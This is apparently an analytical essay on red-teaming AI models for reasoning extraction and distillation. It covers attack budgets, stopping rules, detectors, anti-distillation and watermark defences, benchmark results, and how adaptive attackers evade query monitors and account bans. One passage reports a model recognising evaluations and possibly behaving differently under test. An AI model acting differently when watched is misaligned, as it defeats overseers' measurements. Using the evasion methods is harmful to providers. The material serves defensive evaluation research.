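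Results also depend on whether the target model was trained against the attacker. OpenAI reported that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6, but it had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so the lower figure may not hold for other attackers. To address this problem in the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from a held-out attacker, one that had supplied no training data. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on extraction attacks that had worked in the past, and the reports on the November test don't specify whether any of the six attackers was held out.

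When the attacker wants to copy a model's function, the attacking model is the surrogate, and it should be free to adapt too. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest between a teacher that must remain useful to its customers and a student that adjusts to whatever the teacher does. For example, a provider might shorten its answers so that an ordinary student learns less from them. Before claiming that this defense works, the provider should let the student change its prompts and training method in response.

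### When the attack stops

The stopping rule limits how long the attacker may continue. VentureBeat describes an OpenAI experiment from early 2025 in which an attacker model received feedback on each failed attempt and rewrote its prompt, stopping at the first success or after 25 attempts. Such a rule lets testers report the share of targets successfully attacked within 25 attempts.

A test run that ends at the first success doesn't show whether the attacker could succeed again. Stopping there may be enough when the target is a password or a system prompt. But someone copying a model needs its protected reasoning in bulk, so testers should continue after a success and try the same method on other problems. An attack that took 24 failures to find and then works every time is far more serious than one that works about once in 25 attempts.

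OpenAI's approach to adaptive jailbreaks in the GPT-6 Astra card was to report results at several attack budgets. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model gets credit only if it holds out every time:

$$D(n) = \Pr(\text{no attack succeeds in } n \text{ attempts})$$

$D(n)$ never rises as $n$ grows. Publishing it is much more useful than publishing an average, because readers can look up the budget they are worried about.

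Two prompt injection results in the same card show how much the two kinds of figure can differ. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, averaged over queries, so about 0.2% succeeded. Gray Swan, a company that makes automated attack tools, tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap must come from the different attacks, but part comes from how successes are counted. A rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would be under 0.6% per attempt if each scenario that failed did so only once, and 8.5% per attempt if those scenarios failed every time.

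The number of messages in a conversation also matters. Cisco's testers sent about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks across more than 1,400 longer conversations. Help Net Security reports that Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations, and GPT-5.4's from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on the single-prompt scores could have chosen the wrong model. These rates are for jailbreaks and can't be applied to extraction, but there is little reason to think conversation length matters less there.

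The four news reports on OpenAI's November evaluation give the six attacker models, the four averages, and the fact that the attackers adapted to the victim's replies. They don't give the number of attempts, the number of messages allowed per attempt, the hours or money spent, the stopping rule, or any margin of error. OpenAI describes the exercise as an internal adaptive evaluation with strong automated red-teaming, a description that leaves out the same details.

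The meaning of 0.2% depends on the missing numbers. If it is the chance that a single request succeeds, the burst of 16,000 requests in the July campaign against OpenAI would have yielded about 32 traces, compared with more than 8,600 at the old rate of 54.0%. Thirty-two traces are not much to train a model on, so in that case the new safeguards would have largely defeated a campaign of that size. But if the attackers in the test had only five messages each, someone with fifty might do much better. It also matters whether the testers saw 2 successes in 1,000 attempts or 200 in 100,000, because the first result could easily have been 0 or 5 by chance.

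### Testing the model alone or the whole service

A deployed model usually has several layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, uses classifiers to screen prompts and answers, restricts what callers can do through the interface, and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. Testers can attack one layer or all of them together.

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service. This is a good way to check whether the training worked, because no classifier is there to block outputs the model should have refused. But the results overstate what a customer could get the public service to do. The November evaluation compared models with their safeguards in place, which is closer to what an outside attacker faces.

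Account monitoring is the hardest layer to include in a test because it relies on patterns across many requests and customers, and a few test accounts running for an afternoon may never form one. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts in connection with distillation, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. A one-hour test could end before such a ban, making the attacker look more successful than a real one, who would have lost the account. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillers who spread their work over several providers and routes and switch automatically when one is blocked. Testers who use a single account and give up when it is banned would instead make the monitoring look better than it is. A realistic test needs many accounts, several routes to the model and enough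 days for the monitoring team to respond, ideally without knowing that a test is under way. It is unclear from the reports on OpenAI's evaluation whether its attackers could lose their accounts.

A provider can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring what happens to real attackers. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic announced on 12 October that new classifiers and other measures had cut the reasoning extracted on its platform by 90 to 99 percent, or more. This approach has a clear advantage over a staged test because the attackers have real budgets and motives. But Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises, so its figures may not include attacks that its classifiers miss. The amount extracted would also fall if attackers moved to another provider. Anonymous sources in reporting summarised by IBTimes UK claim that Chinese labs switched to OpenAI, though nobody has verified this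 publicly.

### Scoring

Pooling the results of six attackers hides how well the best one did. If each made the same number of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of 0.2% could mean that all six succeeded 0.2% of the time, or that five never succeeded and one succeeded 1.2% of the time. For the current request, where the average was 0.9%, a single attacker could have reached 5.4%. A real adversary would drop the five methods that failed and keep the one that worked, so the best attacker's score is more relevant than the average. One attacker's average can hide a successful method in the same way, so a test report should break results down by both attacker and method.

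The two columns of OpenAI's table differ in both the model and the safeguards, so the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% could come mostly from better training of the model, mostly from the classifiers and interface changes, or from the combination. To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to run the old model with the new safeguards and the new model with the old ones. It has begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so it could run at least part of that experiment. The answer matters to other developers because they can copy a classifier design more easily than they can retrain a model.

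Tests of a defence should also measure how much it disrupts ordinary customers, because a service that refuses everything can't leak anything. Anthropic said its October safeguards wrongly blocked under 0.1% of legitimate requests, and acknowledged that some developers had to change their software and that it still charges for blocked requests. OpenAI gave no such rate in November, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI did warn developers that if their software alters an earlier part of a conversation, the new models discard the reasoning that followed, which can raise costs and delays and sometimes lowers answer quality.

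Finally, the victim model may behave differently under test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the new models' system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Nobody has shown that this affected the extraction results, but a model that refuses more often when a conversation looks like a test would appear more resistant in the laboratory than it is on the public service. Testers can reduce this risk by making their prompts resemble ordinary customer traffic.

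### Repair and retest

After scoring, the developer fixes the failures and runs the test again. OpenAI used successful extraction attacks as training examples, so the model learned to refuse them while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. It advises other developers to save every successful attack and rerun them all whenever they update their defences, which engineers call regression testing. OpenAI ran regression tests for jailbreaks before it released GPT-6 Astra, and added new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacker models.

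Testers need both to rerun old attacks and to try new ones. Rerunning the old attacks shows whether the repair worked and whether a later change has undone it, but not whether a slightly different attack would succeed. The outside researchers who had recovered reasoning from the three providers' models tried again after the providers acknowledged their report, and were "unable to launch the same attacks", as Tom's Hardware quotes them. That is good evidence that the providers closed the particular routes the researchers had used, but testing whether other routes remain would require new methods.

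A developer also has to retest when the model changes for unrelated reasons. According to passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation in GPT-6.2 but found during the same round of development that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. It responded by adjusting the models' refusals for high-risk requests. A good extraction score for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the developer has tried to improve resistance to extraction.

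### System cards and public guidance

System cards are the natural place to publish these details, but so far they cover extraction only briefly. The robustness chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card covers jailbreaks and prompt injection but includes no test of protected reasoning, although the card came out after the July campaign had ended. The 54.0% figure for that model appeared eleven weeks later, in a separate post about its successor. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI lists stronger protection against unauthorized distillation among its safety highlights. The company has reported more detail for its jailbreak and prompt injection tests, including confidence intervals, results against held-out attackers and results by number of attempts. These would be just as useful for extraction.

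Public guidance doesn't specify how to run an extraction test or how long to run it. RAND's guide rates model extraction as low to moderate in difficulty and high in consequence, and notes that it is relatively easy where a provider has no access controls or query limits, but it includes no test procedure or recommended budget. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes attack methods and the abilities that attackers most want, such as scientific reasoning and software tool use. A test team could use it as a checklist of things to try, but it doesn't specify how long to try them. NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, serve a similar purpose because they classify attacks without providing a test protocol.

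OpenAI gave other developers more practical advice in November. It recommended keeping old attacks for retesting, checking for leaked reasoning both in the model's answers and in the data the model passes to outside tools, and agreeing with partners on when to act against an account. 日本時事新聞 lists no minimum number of attempts or hours among the recommendations. Each developer therefore sets its own limit, so two companies could both report testing for extraction even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent three months.

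## Do defences that stop one extraction attack stop others?

A test like the one OpenAI ran in November measures how well a defence resists the attacks it includes, but an outsider can use a different attack. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran several attacks and defences on the same models, with matched questions and budgets. Earlier studies had varied all of these at once, so a high score could have come from a victim model that was easy to extract as much as from a good method. Most of the defences worked against no more than one attack, partly because some of the surrogate models had learned little in the first place.

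### Four kinds of defence

A provider can look for extraction in the queries it receives. Single queries rarely give an attacker away, so detectors examine many queries together. PRADA, designed for image classifiers, checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow the pattern of normal use. SEAT looks for pairs of unusually similar queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a whole batch of incoming queries with past queries from ordinary customers. They convert each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

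$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

Here $X$ is the incoming batch, $Y$ is an ordinary one, and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries from the two batches named. If both batches cover the same mix of topics, queries resemble those in the other batch about as much as those in their own, and the result is near zero. To set the alarm level, the provider compares ordinary batches with one another and picks the score that 95% of the comparisons fall below, which requires no examples of attacks. If the detector works, the provider can close an account before the attacker has collected enough answers.

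Anti-distillation defences alter the answers so that a surrogate learns less from them. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) uses a small stand-in for the attacker's surrogate to estimate which next tokens would make the surrogate worse at its task, and makes the victim more likely to choose them. DOGe retrains the victim's last layer so that its outputs differ more from those of such a stand-in. Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each finished answer. These defences succeed if the surrogate ends up worse than one trained on unaltered answers while customers lose little, though customers usually lose something. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ADS can cut a surrogate's accuracy by about 40%, but with a 20% drop in the victim's own.

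Provenance defences leave the surrogate as capable as before but try to make it traceable. In Radioactivity, a secret key and the preceding few words select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the provider makes those tokens somewhat more likely. A reader won't notice, but a surrogate trained on many such answers may pick up the same slight preference. The provider can later prompt a suspect model, count the favoured tokens and calculate a p-value, the chance of a count at least that high in a model without the preference. GINSEW and ADFP (antidistillation fingerprinting) embed different signals for the same purpose. Detecting the signal gives the provider evidence for a lawsuit or a ban, but only after the copying has happened.

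Lineage verification also happens afterwards, but the provider doesn't have to mark its answers in advance. DuFFin, the method in the benchmark, asks the victim and the suspect the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they choose the same option. The idea is that a copy should agree with its source more often than an unrelated model does.

### Six attacks on the same victim

In the attack comparison, Liu, Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose weights Meta has published, as the victim. Every surrogate started as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attackers could send the victim 1,000 queries and saw only its text replies. Four of the attacks took their queries from a shared pool. Real people had sent 80% of the pool's requests to chatbots, and the rest came from public question sets in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Model Leeching put questions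 from the pool into its own templates. QEDKS wrote its own queries, expanding three seed questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups to the victim's answers.

The researchers measured capability as average accuracy on six standard tests. They measured fidelity on 3,000 other prompts with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts word by word. On the scale they used, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score around 0. They also recorded repetition, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that had already appeared in it.

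| Attack | How the surrogate trains | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the victim's full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | On the bare answer, with the surrounding text removed | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | On pairs that rank the victim's answer above the surrogate's | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | On full answers to its own questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
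| LoRD | By ranking its own attempts with the help of the victim's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Against a second model that learns to tell surrogate from victim | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching produced equally capable surrogates, but the SeqKD surrogate's answers were far closer to the victim's. Model Leeching discards the victim's phrasing before training, so its surrogate learns the solutions without the style. A provider that looked for copies by comparing texts could easily miss a surrogate made with Model Leeching.

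Scores also differed widely between skills, which the averages don't show. Model Leeching had the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the worst on grade-school mathematics. GAD had the best mathematics score, 86.05%, but got only 35.10% on MMLU.

### More queries without a better copy

The researchers repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Accuracy: 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
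|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Increasing the number of queries a hundredfold raised accuracy only for SODA, by 0.6 points, and did not raise fidelity for any attack. With 10,000 queries, the output of the SeqKD and SODA surrogates had also become repetitive, with repetition scores of 0.464 and 0.406.

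These results do not show that a provider can ignore an attacker who sends 10,000 queries. After 100 queries, four quite different attacks had produced surrogates within 1.8 points of one another on accuracy and 0.013 on fidelity, most likely because a hundred answers had hardly changed the model they all started from. Liu and colleagues give no score for that model before training, so we can't tell how much of the 61% came from the victim, but it may have been very little. If so, the attackers were trying to improve a model that already did well on these tests, and some of them made it worse.

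A real attacker could avoid the damage by training on only 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, or by going back to an earlier surrogate, so extra answers can't make the attacker's best copy worse. The benchmark kept the last version of each surrogate and didn't tune its main training set-up for each budget. Its results are good evidence that the number of queries is a poor measure of what an attacker has gained, but weak evidence about how much a competent attacker could gain from 10,000 answers.

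### Uneven protection

To test the ten defences, the researchers switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting surrogate, and kept the budget at 1,000 queries. They tested the anti-distillation defences against three of the six attacks. The figures are the surrogates' average accuracy.

| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
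| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

ADS lowered the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy by 3.5 points and its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. No other combination changed accuracy by more than 1.1 points, and DOGe slightly improved the QEDKS surrogate. Differences of a point or two may not mean much here, because two SeqKD surrogates elsewhere in the benchmark, trained on unaltered answers from the same Llama victim with the same budget, scored 61.10% and 58.29%.

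There is also reason to doubt that SeqKD and SODA resisted these defences. Even with unaltered answers, the SeqKD surrogate had a fidelity of −0.019, so its answers were about as close to the victim's as unrelated text would be. SeqKD made one pass over the 1,000 answers, while QEDKS made two at ten times the learning rate. Because the SeqKD surrogate learned so little from unaltered answers, altering them could have done little to make it worse. Testing whether ADS protects against SeqKD would require running SeqKD long enough for it to work.

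The query detectors' results differed more sharply between attacks. The researchers divided each attack's 1,000 queries into 20 batches of 50. MMD and SEAT each flagged all 20 QEDKS batches, but of the 20 SeqKD batches, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. PRADA flagged no QEDKS batches and one SeqKD batch. PRADA also flagged one of the four batches of ordinary traffic, but four batches are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

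MMD's failure is striking because it had done so well a few months earlier, in a study led by the same researcher. Liu, Guo and Dong had reported that, across 14 pairings of attack and ordinary traffic, it caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. Those batches held 1,500 queries each. When attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, MMD caught 93.6% of batches of that size but only 4.8% of batches of 100. It still caught nearly all pure attacks with the smaller batches, so batch size probably isn't the main reason it missed SeqKD.

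The source of the queries is a better explanation. The attacks in the earlier study used medical questions, templates and text derived from Wikipedia, while SeqKD mostly sent requests that real people had written for chatbots. The detector responds to unusual subject matter and phrasing, which an attacker with a good supply of natural prompts doesn't need. The PRADA detector had already transferred badly to text. When Liu, Guo and Dong ran it with its original rules, it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

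Another weakness of MMD is that it needs a sample of past traffic that contains no attacks. When attack queries made up 5% of that sample, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%, and the detector caught 0.3% of the batches in which 5% of queries were attacks. A provider that sets up the detector after a slow campaign has begun may therefore treat the campaign as normal traffic.

The provenance signals mostly failed to reach the surrogates. ADFP's detector found almost nothing in any of them. GINSEW's scores were all below $10^{-19}$, and under SODA the unmarked surrogate scored higher than the marked one. Radioactivity produced the most worrying result, because it flagged surrogates trained on unmarked answers. Under QEDKS, the p-value was about 1 in 39 million for the surrogate trained on marked answers and about 1 in 38 million for the one trained on unmarked answers. Either value alone would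 look like overwhelming evidence of copying. Under SODA, the usual 5% threshold would have flagged the unmarked surrogate, with a p-value of 0.0275, but not the marked one, at 0.177. A provider that tested only the suspect model could have accused the wrong developer of training on its marked answers.

DuFFin did no better. On 508 questions, the surrogates from SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS agreed with the victim 25.2%, 25.4% and 46.7% of the time. Four control models, which had never trained on the victim's answers, agreed with it between 27.8% and 70.5% of the time. The surrogate scored higher than the control in only two of the 12 possible pairs. This was a hard test, because three of the controls were Qwen models from the same developer as the victim. But a provider would face the same difficulty in practice, because models from different companies share a good deal of their training data.

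### The cost of rewriting answers

An attacker who suspects that the answers carry a hidden signal can rewrite them before training a model on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried this in two ways, again with the Llama models and SeqKD. They paraphrased the answers with DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, and separately translated every answer into French and back.

The rewriting damaged the surrogates. Depending on the provenance defence, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.6 points after paraphrasing and by 5.2 to 11.4 points after translation. Fidelity fell from between 0.33 and 0.38 to at most 0.17 after paraphrasing and 0.09 after translation. The attackers gained almost nothing, because there was hardly any signal to remove. With Radioactivity, the p-value rose from 0.309 to 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation, but 0.309 was already too high to be evidence of extraction.

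These attackers were also limited. They rewrote each answer once, without feedback from the detector, so they couldn't try several rewrites and keep the least damaging one that worked. The researchers ran both victim models themselves, using published weights, so the attackers had no accounts to lose and no protected reasoning to steal. Every defence was tested only with 1,000 queries. The benchmark shows that these ten defences can fail in simple conditions, but not how any of them would perform as one layer of a commercial service.

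### Defences that protect one skill

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested simpler ways of altering answers, with more data. The victim was Qwen3-14B, the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the attacker collected answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang tried nine defence settings, including these four:

| Defence | Surrogate: maths | Surrogate: code | Surrogate: conversation (out of 10) | Loss in the victim's own maths score |
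|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrase every answer as freely as possible | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| Replace 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% |
| Remove the working and return only the result | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% |

Only the setting that removed the working had a large effect, and only on mathematics. An attacker who wanted a coding assistant would have lost nothing. The small gains in the code column are probably due to chance, since 2.4 points is four of the test's 164 problems.

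The defence also made the victim much less useful to customers, as its own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. In Jiang's description, the provider removes the working after the victim has finished, which shouldn't by itself turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the procedure may often have removed or garbled the result as well. If so, the surrogate did badly partly because it trained on broken answers, and the experiment exaggerates how much a provider gains by hiding the working alone. In any case, this defence is harsher than withholding protected reasoning, which still leaves customers with an explained answer.

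The paraphrasing result is awkward for provenance defences because an attacker can paraphrase answers too, although Jiang treated paraphrasing as something a provider does. In Jiang's study, a small open model rewrote all 10,000 answers without making the surrogate worse, while DIPPER and the translation model in the October benchmark did substantial harm. The effect of rewriting on the surrogate may therefore depend mainly on how good the rewriter is. Neither study tested whether a careful paraphrase also removes the provenance signals.

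Jiang tested only one pair of models, from the same family, and only what Jiang calls a naive attacker, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A more careful attacker could run the code or check the sums and throw away the wrong answers.

### Attackers who adapt

Studies usually assume this naive attacker. Libon and colleagues list seven studies of answer-altering defences that did so, including Jiang's. They propose that every such study should state the attacker's strength by giving the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts, and what the interface allows. The first two can differ because good prompts can be harder to get than answers, so an attacker with few prompts can send each one several times and keep the best reply.

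They applied this to ADS, using the models and the 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems from its original evaluation, and found that small changes to the attacker reversed that evaluation's conclusion. One change needed no extra queries. ADS often leaves repetitive passages in the answers, and deleting them before training raised the surrogate's accuracy well above the level first reported. An attacker could do this without knowing there is a defence, since anyone who reads the data would want to clean it.

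Allouah and colleagues tested another attacker who sends no extra queries. During training, the attacker estimates how much each answer improves the surrogate on a few held-out problems and gives the more useful answers more weight. On two sets of mathematics problems, this weighting raised surrogates' accuracy against leading defences by roughly 50%, so a surrogate that would score 30% with ordinary training would score about 45%.

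Their mathematics helps to explain why this works. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value to a surrogate of training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A provider that wants to release as little value as possible, while staying close to its original model, should change the probability of each answer to

$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The attacker's best reply is to weight the answers it receives by $e^{\eta v(x,y)}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly it favours useful ones. Multiplying the two gives

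$$\pi_{\text{effective}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(\eta - \lambda) v(x,y)}$$

If $\eta$ equals $\lambda$, the attacker's reweighting cancels the defence. For example, if the provider makes a useful kind of answer a third as common, the attacker can count each one three times. The cancellation is never perfect in practice, because the two sides estimate value differently and the attacker can't reweight an answer it never received. Still, this suggests that a defence of this kind mostly forces the attacker to collect more answers.

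In a June 2026 position paper, *Benchmarking unauthorized distillation should be attack-defense co-evaluation under API constraints*, Kurmanji, Au and colleagues argue that researchers should test attacks and defences together, under the limits that a real interface imposes. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the proposal separates four things that studies tend to mix: how the attacker gathers answers, how well it trains on a fixed set of them, whether the provider detects the attacker, and what the provider does next. Kurmanji and colleagues did not build the benchmark they proposed. The October benchmark covers much of the proposal, but its attackers never had to respond to a blocked query or a closed account.

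Research on other kinds of attack shows how much adapting to a defence can matter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and put substantial resources into them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against one, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

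Those percentages don't carry over to extraction. Someone copying a model's function needs thousands of useful answers, and the detectors that Nasr and colleagues beat were built to flag suspicious messages rather than suspicious customers. The comparison is much closer for protected reasoning, where the attacker also tries to get a model to produce text it was trained to withhold. Early studies in both fields tested defences against attacks that weren't designed to beat them, and most defences against extraction still have no better evidence.

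### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reasonably reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbeatable to be worthwhile. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends defence in depth, in which several imperfect measures together make an attack harder. Nasr and colleagues grant that the detectors they defeated can still block unsophisticated attackers. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on protecting image-generating services, considers query monitoring valuable for finding abuse, though it notes that an attacker can slow down extraction queries or mix them with ordinary traffic.

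There is some evidence that attackers who try to evade detection end up with a less accurate copy of the model. Liu, Guo and Dong tested an attacker who copied a film-review classifier using queries chosen to look more like ordinary traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one selection method and to 78% with another. The copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might avoid this trade-off, for instance by paraphrasing its best queries instead of replacing them.

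The strength of the reply depends on whether the attacker pays once or keeps paying. Suppose an attacker's engineers spend $20,000 finding a way around an answer-altering defence. That adds $20 per answer for an attacker who wants 1,000 answers, but only two cents per answer for one who wants a million. The defence therefore deters small operators but barely affects large ones, who are probably the greater worry. If a monitoring system closes accounts after a certain amount of suspicious traffic, the attacker keeps needing new accounts, so their costs grow as the campaign continues.

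Defences also cost the provider money, often on every answer it sells. Allouah and colleagues report that a model protected by the leading defence in their comparison took 2.9 times as long to answer mathematics problems as the unprotected model. With their own method, it took 1.6 times as long. A company with millions of customers could easily spend more on such a defence than the defence costs the attackers.

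To judge how much a defence adds to an attacker's costs, a provider needs to know how many more queries the attacker must send to get an equally good surrogate. If the attacker needs 1,000 answers without the defence and 3,000 with it, the defence triples what the attacker pays for queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested every defence with 1,000 queries and Jiang tested every one with 10,000, so a provider can't work out this increase from either study.

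## What does a longer attack gain?

A real attacker can keep going after a test would have stopped, but the benefit depends on how they use the extra time. With ten times as long, they might send ten times as many queries, or send the same number and think more between them.

| What the attacker has more of | What it helps to extract |
|---|---|
| Queries | The model's function and parameters, and hidden text in bulk once a method works |
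| Independent attempts | A single piece of hidden text, such as a system prompt or a memorised passage |
| Turns in a conversation | Mainly hidden text |
| Knowledge of the defence | Anything behind a filter, a trained refusal or account monitoring |
| Calendar time | Anything exposed by a flaw that nobody has found yet |

Extra queries stop helping once the attacker has enough. After the attack on Pythia-1.4B had found the model's width, further queries revealed nothing more about the width. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, surrogates mostly did not improve when the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000.

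Testers can speed up some of these gains but not others. A hundred programs running for an hour can make as many attempts as one program running for a hundred hours. But a hundred people working separately for an hour each won't learn what one person learns in a hundred hours, and none of them can use a method that hasn't been discovered yet. So two tests described as "one hundred hours" long could be very different.

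### One success in many attempts

Suppose each attempt to extract a piece of hidden text succeeds with probability $p$. It fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and the expected number of successes is $np$. The table uses $p = 0.2\%$, the average rate at which OpenAI's automated attackers recovered earlier reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra.

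| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 346 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 16,000 | over 99.99% | 32 |

With the new safeguards, an attacker who needs only one success has a 50% chance of getting it within about 346 attempts. With the original safeguards, where 54.0% of attempts succeeded, two attempts gave a 79% chance. An attacker who can make several thousand attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once against either set of safeguards.

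An attacker who wants training material needs many successes, and the new safeguards cut that attacker's yield by a factor of 270, however long the attack lasts. The test result is therefore much more reassuring about the risk of someone copying a model from its reasoning than about the risk of someone extracting one particular secret.

An attacker can also choose the less well-defended route. At the 0.9% success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request, 77 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. All these figures depend on what OpenAI counted as an attempt.

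### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that nobody blocks the attacker, and that $p$ stays the same. None of these is quite true of a real service.

Attempts aren't independent when they fail for the same reason. A filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it the next time. As an extreme case, suppose a method always works on 0.2% of problems and never works on the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.2%, but a thousand attempts on one problem are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt. The attacker has to try different problems instead. Someone collecting reasoning in bulk would do that anyway, but someone who wants one customer's system prompt has no other target to try.

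Blocking limits the number of attempts per account. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the provider closes each account after 20 attempts, one account has about a 4% chance of success, and an attacker needs 18 accounts for an even chance. This makes the attack harder but not impossible. A limit on each account also does little against an attacker who makes only a few attempts from each of many accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, the 16,000 extraction requests that OpenAI logged in July came from more than 4,000 users, an average of under four each.

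The success rate per attempt can rise as the attacker learns or fall as the provider makes repairs. Suppose it starts at 0.2% and doubles after every 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 400 attempts is 95%, compared with 55% at a constant rate. If repairs instead halve the rate after every 100 attempts, the chance is 31% after 400 attempts and never gets much above 33%, however long the attack lasts. A test with a few hundred attempts may be too short to show whether the rate is rising or falling, particularly if it produces only one or two successes.

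### Counting attempts in the definition

Researchers who study memorised training data have added the number of attempts to their measure of success. The usual test, discoverable extraction, gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and counts the passage as extractable if the model continues it word for word. Testers normally use greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating the prompt would produce the same answer.

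Commercial services usually pick tokens with some randomness, and their customers can ask as often as they like. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first 36 tokens of the hidden ending were all the model's top choice, but the 37th was its second choice. Greedy sampling, which always takes the top choice, went wrong at the 37th token and never returned to the original text. Random sampling produced the whole ending 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six tries on average.

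Their measure is $(n, p)$-discoverable extraction. A passage is extractable in this sense if a user who asks $n$ times has a chance of at least $p$ of seeing the exact ending at least once. Here $p$ is the chance of success over the whole attack, while $p_z$ is the chance on a single try. The number of tries needed follows from the formula above:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the passage with $p_z = 16.2\%$, a user needs 4 tries for a 50% chance and 14 for a 90% chance.

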